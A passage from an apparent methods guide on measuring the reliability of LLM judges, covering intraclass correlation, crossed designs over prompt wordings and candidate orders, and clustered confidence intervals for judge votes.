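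Yagubyan reports an intraclass correlation of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini in the experiment where the two judges scored each answer 50 times. A single score is therefore a better guide to how the judge rates an answer relative to the others when the judge is GPT-4.1-mini. With a correlation of 0.77, the design effect makes 50 scores for one answer worth about 1.3 independent scores for estimating the judge's average score across all answers.

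Yagubyan says the variance between answers reflects "genuine quality differences", but the statistic can't show that. A judge that always gives long answers an extra point will do so in all 50 runs, which raises the correlation just as real differences in quality would.

The figure also depends on which answers the researcher chose. Yagubyan's closely matched answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, with a variance of about 0.44 between answers and 0.36 between repeated scores of one answer, which gives a pooled ratio of 0.55. If the answers had ranged more widely, with a standard deviation of two points, the variance between them would have been 4 and the ratio 4/4.36, or 0.92, even though the judge was no steadier. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* warns that a low value can mean the tasks were too alike. A developer can likewise raise the ρ for wordings by adding stranger wordings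 to the set.

### Telling which ρ a paper reports

The numerator of an intraclass correlation (ρ) is the variance between groups, so its meaning depends on what the paper uses as a group. Statisticians often call the groups "subjects", even when they are answers or maths problems. ρ includes no variance from anything that stayed the same throughout the study, such as a single prompt.

An intraclass correlation can describe one vote or an average of several, and the design effect needs the figure for one vote. *Metric Match* (2026) uses ICC(3,k), the reliability of an average over k raters. If the raters are repeated calls to one judge and a single vote has an intraclass correlation of ρ, the value for an average of k votes is kρ/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. A ρ of 0.5 becomes 0.91 when k is 10. Putting 0.91 into the design effect for ten votes gives 9.2 instead of the correct 5.5. The second term in the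 brackets is usually k for an average and 1 for a single vote, as in the ICC(2,1) that Yagubyan uses.

Work on panels of different judges also uses Kish's formula, but with another definition of ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) has nine models vote once per item at temperature 0 and records where each one departs from the majority label of human annotators. Its ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all 36 pairs. Bay and Yearick cite this value as about 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about two independent votes. This ρ measures how often different models fail on the same items and doesn't reflect random sampling from a single judge.

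| What the votes in a cluster share | What differs between clusters | What a high ρ means |
|---|---|---|
| One item, under one prompt | The item, among those with the same true label | Repeating an item adds little to an estimate of the judge's error rate |
| One answer, scored many times | The answer | A single score separates the answers well |
| One item, seen by different judges | The item | The judges tend to make the same mistakes |
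| One wording, for a single item | The wording | Repeating a wording adds little to an estimate of the average over wordings |

The developer with ten votes under one wording needs the ρ in the last row. None of the published figures above measures it. Estimating it requires repeated votes on the same item under several wordings.

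## Collecting votes across wordings and candidate orders

Suppose a developer has 9 votes out of 10 for A, all from one setup. A judge that votes for A 90% of the time under every wording is as likely to produce that count as the 90%/10% judge is under a wording that favours A. The prompt-level variance is 0 for the first judge and 0.16 for the second. Even unlimited votes from the same setup would fit both values, so statisticians say that the prompt-level variance is not *identified*.

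The developer has to vary the setup, in a pattern that keeps the effects of wording, order and sampling apart.

### A crossed design

Feng and colleagues use a *crossed* design, in which every wording appears with both candidate orders. A developer can build one in five steps:

1. Write K wordings of the judging instructions before collecting any votes.
2. Combine each wording with both candidate orders, which makes 2K setups.
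3. Call the judge at least twice in each setup.
4. Record which answer each vote went to, whatever letter or position the judge named.
5. Use the same 2K setups for every item.

Here is an invented result for one item, with four wordings and five votes per setup:

| Votes for A | A shown first | B shown first | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Wording 2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
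| Wording 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Wording 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| All wordings | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 26 of 40 |

A developer who had used only the first wording, with A first, would have seen a unanimous vote. Across all the setups, A gets 65% of the votes. The bottom row shows the effect of order, and the right-hand column shows the effect of wording, although some of the spread in such small counts is chance. A gets two fewer votes in second place than in first under every wording. If the drop had differed between wordings, that would have suggested an *interaction*, meaning the size of the order effect depends on the wording.

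Two calls per setup are the minimum because, as with the coin-flip and wording-bound judges, one vote per wording can't separate wording from chance. Suppose the vote rate for A is p under one wording and q under another, with the order held fixed. Two calls under the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and one call under each wording agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Averaging the within-wording agreement over the two wordings and subtracting the agreement across them leaves

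(p − q)².

If a judge choosing between two candidates picks the first 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under another, two calls agree 70% of the time on average when they use the same wording and 66% of the time when they use different wordings. The gap of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 difference between the two rates.

Feng and colleagues tested how much chance can distort estimates of prompt-level variance. They gave a Qwen judge the same prompt under several labels, as if the copies were different wordings, so the true prompt-level variance was zero. With two calls per setup, the ordinary calculation gave 0.0406 on their scale, while a corrected version based on agreement between separate calls gave −0.0053, which is zero apart from noise. In a comparison of judges, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 before the correction, but its corrected prompt-level variance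 was less than a third of Gemma-3's.

The fifth step matters whenever there is more than one item. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording affected 25 judges, using 880 items and five wordings for each kind of task. It used only two of the five wordings on each item, so different wordings were tested on different items, and the data can't show whether one wording is steadier than another. In an earlier build, the wordings also rotated in step with the alternation of true and false statements, so the pair of wordings revealed the right answer.

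### Choosing the wordings

The prompts have to differ only in phrasing, because the design measures variance across whatever prompts the developer includes. They need the same task, rubric (the criteria for judging), answer format and scoring mode, such as choosing between two answers or scoring one. Wordings that meet these conditions are *exchangeable*, meaning that before the votes come in, nobody has a reason to expect one wording to favour A more than another does.

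*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how one unsuitable prompt can distort an estimate of prompt-related variance. Messing used five prompt variants on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that needs no judge. One variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded that variant. Keeping it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%, and nearly all of that share would have come from the missing instruction.

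Bellibatlu and colleagues made a similar mistake in a version of their benchmark that they later withdrew. One template asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other templates, and a judge that answered both kinds correctly was counted as contradicting itself. They noticed the problem because the rate of apparent reversals was almost identical for every judge. Their current audit checks that two wordings ask for the same answer labels with the same meanings, use vocabulary from the same task, and are not near-copies of each other. One pair that passes is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO".

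Adding worked examples to a prompt changes the judging procedure as well as the wording. When Feng and colleagues replaced paraphrased prompts with prompts containing examples, Qwen's order effect rose from 0.098 to 0.167 and its wording effect almost vanished. An instruction to think step by step, like the one in Yagubyan's second template, also changes the procedure. Mixing such prompts with plain ones inflates the prompt-level variance.

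Near-duplicate wordings cause the opposite error. If all ten wordings are the same sentence with different punctuation, they will probably produce almost the same vote rate, and the developer will conclude that phrasing doesn't affect the judge's votes. But it is hard to tell from the text alone which changes are too small to matter. Feng and colleagues wrote 48 prompts in four families: lexical (different words), syntactic (different sentence structure), discourse (different presentation) and clause order (the same five sentences in 12 different sequences). When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the prompt-level variance rose by a similar amount in each family, so even reordering identical sentences must have changed the vote rate on some items. Drawing wordings from all four families is a reasonable way to avoid a set that is too uniform.

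Neither team had people check that its wordings had the same meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues concede that "factually correct" and "accurate" may not be synonyms for every judge, so some of the variance they attribute to phrasing could come from small differences in meaning. A developer with a few wordings can ask a colleague to compare them and mark any that might change a careful person's verdict. The colleague has to do this before the votes are collected, because removing a wording for its unusual verdicts would remove the variance that the design is meant to measure.

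### Balancing the candidate order

Unlike wordings, the two candidate orders need no sampling, because the developer can use each for half the calls. If a judge always picks the first answer, 20 calls give 20 votes for A when A is always first and none when B is always first. Ten calls in each order give exactly 10 votes for A. Shuffling the order separately for each call also gives 10 on average, but one answer will sometimes come first more often by chance, and about a quarter of such batches will split 13–7 or more unevenly. Balancing the orders removes this source of error without extra calls.

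An undecided judge would also give about 10 of 20, so the developer should count the votes for each order separately. The position-bound judge would give 10 of 10 in one order and 0 of 10 in the other, while the undecided judge would give about 5 of 10 in each. Feng and colleagues collected votes from Qwen at temperature 0 in groups of four, using two wordings in both orders. The votes split evenly between the two answers in 929 groups, and in 905 of those all four votes went to whichever answer came first.

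Each wording needs as many votes with A first as with B first. If A came first under half of the wordings and second under the rest, the totals would balance, but a difference in votes between the two halves could come from wording or from order.

The withdrawn version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' paper always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer regardless of content would have looked perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. The current version presents every pair in both orders, so that judge's accuracy would be 50%.

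### How often order and wording change the verdict

*Reliability without Validity* reports the largest recent measurement of order effects, covering 21 judges at temperature 0 with a single template. Its position-bias score is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer is from one half. On MT-Bench, the score ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004.

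For 16 of the judges, the researchers also repeated each call three to five times in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeat reliability, 0.992, and the largest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-largest bias, 0.125, and a reliability of 0.988. Sampling noise can't explain such consistent position preferences, and repeating the calls in only one order would not have revealed them.

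Order tends to matter more when the choice is hard. Swapping the answers changed the median judge's verdict on about 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of items in JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. Judges with built-in reasoning had it switched off, so the figures may not hold for them with reasoning on.

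Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping the order of the two answers reversed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, and 11.7% to 14.7% of the verdicts from each of four MiniMax models. They report no repeat calls for this test, so some reversals could be noise. Noise probably accounts for only a small share of the Qwen model's reversals, because in another of their experiments, at a higher temperature, its repeated votes were so highly correlated that two of them would disagree on only 1% to 3% of items. The MiniMax models' repeated votes were less consistent, so noise may account for more of their reversals.

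For rewording, the best evidence is Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark, because it has the repeat calls that Yagubyan's template test lacked. Each judge saw an item under two wordings and again under repeats of the same wording, nearly always at temperature 0. The cost of rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings:

| Task | What the judge does | Average agreement lost to rewording |
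|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Scores a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 percentage points |
| Factuality | Labels a statement correct or incorrect | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Picks the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Picks the passage that better answers a query | 3.4 points |

Claude Haiku, for example, repeated its coherence score 99.8% of the time under the same wording but only 79.2% of the time under a different wording. Much of the drop in agreement on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its score slightly. Merging the scores into high and low reduced the average drop to 7.4 points.

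Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. When the analysis accounted for this, the loss clearly exceeded two points only for coherence and factuality. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider two points the smallest important loss, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. None of their 25 judges are from OpenAI.

For a two-way verdict, this loss is the average of (p − q)² over items. At temperature 0 most vote rates are close to 0 or 1, so a loss of 5.7 points on factuality means roughly that the verdict reverses completely on one item in 18 and does not change on the others. The average prompt-level variance therefore describes few individual items well.

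Feng and colleagues' crossed data provide the closest estimate of the ρ that a developer with ten votes from one setup needs. Variation between calls made up 76.3% of the total for Qwen3.6 and 88.5% for GPT-OSS. Differences between setups made up the remaining 23.7% and 11.5%, which are the values of ρ for a claim about the average over the study's six wordings and both orders. At these values, ten votes from one setup are worth about 3.2 independent votes for Qwen3.6 and 4.9 for GPT-OSS. For Gemma-3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest single source of variation, so variation between calls made up less than half of the total, ρ was above 0.5, and ten votes were worth fewer than two independent votes. These are averages over 50 items, and the value for a particular item could be far from them.

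### Keeping the calls independent

Each call should start a new conversation. If the developer asks again in the same chat, the judge's input includes its previous verdict, which may influence the next one.

Software that caches responses can return the first reply every time it receives the same request, so ten votes may be ten copies of one. *Reliability without Validity* switched off response caching for its repeat runs for this reason. Prompt caching, in which a provider saves its processing of the input text, is harmless because the judge still generates a new reply. A fixed *seed*, the starting number for the software's random draws, can also produce identical replies. Changing the seed for each call or leaving it unset avoids this problem.

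Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. If a developer runs one wording on Monday and another on Friday, an update in between will look like an effect of wording. Running the setups in a shuffled sequence spreads any such change over all of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues also save the model version that the provider reports with each call, which reveals an update afterwards only if the reported version changed.

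The surrounding software can matter as much as the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both through direct calls and through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's calls. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. With it, agreement between repeats fell from 99.8% to 68.4% on coherence and from 100% to 91.0% on factuality, where the measured loss from rewording also shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0. They warn that such noise hides a judge's sensitivity to wording, and they set aside results where repeat agreement is below 90%. The smaller figure may still be the relevant one for counting votes if the developer will use the harness, since it reflects the gap between vote rates under those conditions, but it would be wrong for direct calls.

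Discarding votes can also distort the count. Suppose 20 calls produce six votes for A, one for B and 13 ties. Dropping the ties leaves "6 of 7 for A", which hides that the judge usually called a tie. The distortion is worse if some wordings produce more ties than others, because the remaining votes then come mostly from the wordings that produce fewer ties. Feng and colleagues keep four outcomes: a vote for A, a vote for B, a tie or an invalid output. In one of their tests, 81.7% of Claude Haiku's outputs were invalid, so the valid ones alone would have been a poor guide to the judge's behaviour.

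Replacing an unreadable output with a default verdict is worse, because the default looks like a real vote. Yang and colleagues ran a debate experiment in which the software recorded A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. The software did not log how often this happened, so they treat the results as only suggestive.

The developer should record refusals as a separate category. One Claude Sonnet judge declined about a quarter of the calls in Bellibatlu and colleagues' relevance task, which uses medical text, while most other judges declined none. Rewording the prompt can also change whether a judge answers, so the developer should report how many calls in each setup produced a usable vote.

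### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical votes

Some repeated calls at temperature 0 give different results, although they should match exactly. *Reliability without Validity* reports average reliability at temperature 0 of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench among the 16 judges with repeat runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that agreement between repeats ranged from 63% to 100% across combinations of judge and task, and was lowest for DeepSeek V4 Flash on coherence. Messing cites a study in which such variation moved results by up to nine percentage points.

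A likely cause is floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A model's score for each token comes from long chains of such sums. Providers process several customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the hardware groups the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

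The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can put the other one ahead, which can lead the judge's reasoning to a different verdict. The variation therefore depends on the provider's traffic as well as on the judge, and calls sent together may share the same conditions. The variation can also be very small. In Feng and colleagues' tests, two calls to Qwen3.6-27B at temperature 0 disagreed less than 1% of the time. A developer can find out how much a judge's verdicts vary at temperature 0 only by repeating calls at that setting too, preferably at different times of day.

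## Putting a confidence interval on the combined verdict

Suppose a developer writes eight wordings and calls the judge five times under each to compare answers A and B. Five calls don't divide evenly between the two candidate orders, so the developer shuffles the order on every call. Under the eight wordings, A gets these votes out of five:

5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 1, 1.

That makes 28 of 40 votes, or 70%. The developer wants to claim that the judge prefers A, meaning that it votes for A more than half the time on average across wordings of this kind.

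A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The percentage that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the naive standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or 0.072, so the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.84. It excludes one half, so the claim seems well supported.

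### Treating each wording as one observation

The simplest correction is to replace the 40 votes with eight vote rates, one per wording: 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their standard deviation is 0.338, so the standard error of their average is 0.338/√8, or 0.12. The eight rates already include the noise from having only five votes per wording, so the developer doesn't have to add it separately.

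The multiplier of 1.96 also has to change, because it is correct only when the standard deviation is known, and eight rates give only a rough estimate of it. The t distribution accounts for this with a larger multiplier. Its size depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which here are the number of wordings minus one. With seven degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.36 and the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.98. This interval includes one half, so the votes don't establish that the judge prefers A on average.

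The design effect leads to the same standard error, but it requires estimates of the two variances. Within the wordings, p̂(1 − p̂) averages 0.11. Five votes understate the variance slightly, so the developer multiplies by 5/4, which gives a σ_S² of 0.1375. The eight vote rates have a variance of 0.338², or 0.1143, but sampling noise accounts for 0.1375/5 of that, or 0.0275. Subtracting it leaves a σ_P² of 0.0868. The variance of a single vote is the sum of σ_P² and σ_S², about 0.224, and ρ is 0.0868/0.2243, or 0.387. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.387, or 2.55, and

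standard error = √(0.224/40 × 2.55) = 0.12.

The two calculations give the same result, apart from rounding, when every wording has the same number of votes. The 40 votes provide about as much evidence as 16 independent votes.

If the claim covers only these eight wordings, only the variation within each wording counts, so the standard error falls to 0.059 and the interval is 0.58 to 0.82. The votes therefore support a preference for A across these eight wordings, but not across wordings in general. The naive interval is too wide for the first claim and too narrow for the second.

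When the developer has used both candidate orders equally, each wording still counts as one observation, because its two orders share the same phrasing. In the earlier example with four wordings, each wording got ten votes across both orders, and A received 8, 8, 6 and 4 of them. Those four rates give a standard error of 0.10 and, with three degrees of freedom, an interval of 0.35 to 0.95.

### Intervals near 0 and 1

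The t interval works best when the rates have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but vote rates often cluster at 0 or 1. If all eight wordings had given A five votes out of five, the standard deviation of the rates would have been zero and the interval would have shrunk to a single point.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, document this failure in model evaluations. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal and so justifies the 1.96. They simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals captured the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. For independent yes-or-no results they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

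(np̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²),

with z = 1.96. It stays between 0 and 1 and keeps some width after a unanimous vote.

Anglin adapts the Wilson interval to clustered data by replacing n with an effective sample size. For the eight-wording votes, the developer divides 40 by the design effect to get 15.7, then multiplies by (1.96/2.36)² to allow for the seven degrees of freedom. Using the result, 10.8, as n in the Wilson formula with p̂ = 0.7 gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.89. The adapted Wilson interval is a better default than the t interval when the estimate is far from one half.

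Anglin's simulations support making both adjustments. They group texts by person, which has the same statistical structure as grouping votes by wording. With 20 people, about 30 texts each and a ρ of about 0.1, an interval closely related to the Wilson interval had coverage of 93.0% after the first adjustment and 94.7% after both. Across samples of 5 to 50 people, ignoring the clusters gave coverage of only about 65%.

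After a unanimous vote, the developer can't estimate ρ from the data. A cautious choice is to assume ρ is 1, so that eight wordings count as eight votes. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 8 runs from 0.68 to 1, compared with 0.91 to 1 for 40 independent votes.

### The clustered standard error

Averaging by wording is easy when every wording has the same number of usable votes. When the numbers differ, a *clustered standard error* works directly on the individual votes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the method from the social sciences into language model evaluation. Miller's clusters are groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. Write y for a vote and ȳ for the average of all n votes. The formula is

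SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where the sum covers every pair of different votes from the same cluster, counted in both directions. If two votes in a cluster fall on the same side of the average, their product is positive and raises the standard error. If votes in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller found that clustering made the standard error for Anthropic models 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has fewer. Miller also warns against treating several answers to the same question as separate questions, which is the same mistake as counting repeated votes as independent.

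For the eight-wording votes, the formula gives a standard error of 0.112, slightly below the 0.120 from the wording averages. With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 0.48 to 0.92, which still just includes one half.

### Resampling whole wordings

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the original one. The developer draws eight wordings at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and keeps all five votes for each wording drawn. The average of the new dataset is one bootstrap result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual votes instead would break up the clusters and produce the naive interval again.

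For a simple average, the bootstrap has little advantage over a formula. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed tested both methods in simulations where a model answered each of 200 inputs five times. The bootstrap, which resampled whole inputs, gave 95.2% coverage and the formula gave 94.7%, with intervals of almost identical width. The engineers still prefer the bootstrap because it also works for statistics without a convenient formula, such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

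A *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples the wordings and then resamples the votes within each one. The evidence on it looks contradictory. In Indeed's simulations its coverage was about 99%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, it reached 94.7% while resampling whole people reached only 91.7%. (Anglin had added an artificial person with one success and one failure to both versions, to stop intervals collapsing.)

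The number of clusters probably explains most of the difference. Resampling a small set of clusters understates the variance, and the second round of resampling adds variance that happens to offset this. On the eight-wording votes, resampling whole wordings gives a standard error of 0.112 and the hierarchical version gives 0.123, on either side of 0.120. With Indeed's 200 inputs, there was almost no understatement to offset.

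Indeed also tested taking the majority of each input's repeated answers and then bootstrapping the majorities. Coverage fell to 6.7% with three answers per input and to zero with five. The intervals weren't especially narrow, but they described the majority answer rather than a single answer. If a single answer is right 70% of the time on every input, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. The eight-wording votes have the same problem on a smaller scale, because A wins the majority under six of the eight wordings (75%), while its average vote rate is 70%.

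### A hierarchical model

The developer can instead model how the votes arose. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, each cluster has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) around the overall average, and the votes in the cluster are random draws at that rate. A Bayesian calculation weights many combinations of overall average and spread by how well each predicts the observed counts. The interval is the range of overall averages that holds 95% of the weight.

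In their simulations of clustered questions, only the Bayesian method had correct coverage at every sample size. Coverage from Miller's clustered standard errors was too low on small samples. The simulations gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because the data came from the same model and starting assumptions that it used. With other starting assumptions, its coverage generally still matched or beat that of the normal-approximation formulas. The simulations did not include a Wilson interval adjusted for clustering, which Anglin found to work well.

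A hierarchical model is most useful when wordings have very different numbers of votes, or when the developer has many items and wants to use them all to estimate how much wording matters. With a single item and a few wordings, the result depends heavily on the developer's prior assumption about the spread between wordings, so that assumption belongs in the report.

### Why a few wordings are not enough

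Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. The formula uses each wording's distance from the sample average, and the total squared distance from the sample average is never larger than that from the true average. For equal clusters, this multiplies the standard error by √((G − 1)/G), where G is the number of clusters, which is 0.94 for eight wordings and 0.82 for three. The estimate is also noisy, so some samples of wordings will look far more uniform than wordings really are.

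The table gives the coverage of the uncorrected formula with 1.96, and the t multiplier the developer should use with the corrected standard error. The values assume equal numbers of votes and normally distributed wording averages.

| Wordings | Coverage of the uncorrected "95%" interval | Correct t multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.71 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 8 | 89% | 2.36 |
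| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 |

With two or three wordings, the correct interval will usually be too wide to be useful. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that three wordings give an imprecise estimate of the effect of wording. Under the same normal assumption, if the standard deviation between wordings' averages is estimated from three wordings, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With eight wordings, the range is about two-thirds to twice the estimate.

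Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on real benchmark results. In GSM-Symbolic, each template generates many variants of a maths problem. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured coverage, which is how often the interval contained the model's score on the full pool. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the naive interval had 51% coverage. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, compared with 97% when the problems came from 50 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories. With one repository, coverage was zero, because a single repository provides no information about differences between repositories.

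Adding wordings is the best remedy. If that isn't possible, the t multiplier is the minimum correction, although *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that it can also be unreliable when clusters are few or very unequal. The paper recommends two alternatives. One is the *jackknife*, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. When each wording has the same number of votes, the jackknife gives the same 0.12 as the wording averages. When the numbers of votes differ, it is usually more reliable than the standard formula.

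The *wild cluster bootstrap* tests whether the true average equals a particular value, such as one half. The eight rates differ from one half by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3. If the true average is one half and wordings are equally likely to err in either direction, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 256 possible patterns of signs, and 44 of them give an average at least as far from one half as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 44/256, or 0.17, close to the 0.14 from a t test. With five wordings there are only 32 patterns, so even unanimous results give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.06. A developer therefore needs at least six wordings for this test to reject an even split at the 5% level.

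Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from other data and widen the naive interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. For single-attempt scores, this brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated samples, including those from a single repository. A developer with 9 of 10 votes from one setup could use the ρ of 0.237 implied by Feng and colleagues' data for Qwen3.6, which widens the Wilson interval from 0.60–0.98 to 0.37–0.99. This is only a rough guide, and Qiu cautions that a ρ estimated for one model may not apply to another.

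### One wording shared by a whole benchmark

Most developers use a judge on many items, often with the same prompt for all of them. Items and wordings are then crossed, because any item could appear with any wording. A judge's rate on a benchmark, such as the share of answers it accepts, has four sources of variation:

- σ_I², differences between items
- σ_W², the shift that a wording causes on all items together
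- σ_IW², the further effect of a wording on particular items
- σ_S², the sampling variance of a single vote.

If the developer judges N items under each of V wordings, with R calls for every combination, the variance of the overall average is

σ_I²/N + σ_W²/V + σ_IW²/(NV) + σ_S²/(NVR).

With one wording, V is 1 and the second term is σ_W², however many items there are. Clustering on items can't capture this term because the item-clustered formula uses only the differences between items. A wording that makes the judge stricter with every answer moves the average but leaves those differences unchanged.

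Suppose changing the wording shifts a judge's overall acceptance rate by a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the other three variances add up to 0.25. With one vote per item under a single wording, the naive interval gets worse as the benchmark grows:

| Items | Naive standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.8 points | 91% |
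| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | 25% |

Judging every item under ten prompt wordings would cut the wording's contribution to the uncertainty from 3 points to about 1. With dozens of wordings, that contribution can become smaller than the one from the choice of items. For example, when Feng and colleagues estimated how much Qwen's prompt-level variance rises at temperature 0, the choice of items contributed a standard error of 0.0084 and the choice of prompts contributed 0.0027.

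For a single item, the prompt-level variance includes both σ_W² and σ_IW². Over a large benchmark, σ_IW² mostly averages out, because a wording that favours one answer may count against another. A judge can therefore be very sensitive to wording on individual items and still give a stable benchmark score. A comparison between two chatbots is more reliable still if the judge uses the same prompt for both, because a shift common to both scores cancels in the difference.

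A bootstrap for crossed data has to resample both dimensions. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) arranges the data in a table, samples rows and columns independently with replacement, and keeps the cells where they meet. Here the rows would be items and the columns would be wordings. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), no exact bootstrap exists for such data, but the pigeonhole bootstrap tends to overestimate the variance slightly, which is safer than underestimating it. It can't compensate for having only two or three wordings.

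Items can themselves be clustered. Bellibatlu and colleagues drew the 250 relevance items in their benchmark from only 50 topics, so they recalculated their intervals by resampling topics and other source records. Their conclusions didn't change. They also found that their script had missed the grouping for two of the four tasks, so intervals labelled as clustered by source were actually clustered by item.

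### How much wording matters in a real benchmark

Messing applies the crossed formula most fully, in a method called total evaluation error. It models each score as the sum of an overall average; effects for the item, prompt, temperature and judge; interactions between pairs of these; and random error. The model treats items and prompts as samples from larger sets, and judges and temperatures as fixed because developers choose them deliberately. A small pilot provides the variances, which a formula like the one above converts into a standard error for any planned design.

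Messing found that naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in a safety benchmark and a political content labelling task. The corrected intervals were therefore about 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide as the naive ones.

Messing showed that more data can reduce coverage, using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two chatbots. Three AI judges scored each match under five prompts. Messing treated the average over all 15 judge-prompt combinations as the true value and tested intervals computed from one judge and one prompt. Their coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, as the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Coverage of the corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%.

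That fall reflects the choice of both judge and prompt, so it overstates the problem for someone whose claim concerns one particular judge. The good coverage of the corrected intervals is also less reassuring because they allow for new prompts and judges, but the test checked only whether they contained the average of a fixed panel, which is easier. The intervals also use a multiplier of 1.96, although a claim about prompts in general calls for a larger one when it is based on five prompts.

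Messing's safety results seem at first to contradict the whole concern with wording. Three judges assessed 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether chatbot replies are safe. The shares below are of the variance of the benchmark average, not of single votes:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
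| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Prompt, on its own | under 0.5% |

The last row means that no prompt made all three judges noticeably stricter or more lenient together. The prompt-by-judge row means that prompts shifted individual judges in different directions. For a developer with one judge, both rows reflect the effects of wording. Messing's formula divides the two interactions with judges by the number of judges, so their contributions triple when there is one judge instead of three, while variance from the choice of judge drops out. By this rough calculation, wording would account for about a third of the remaining variance.

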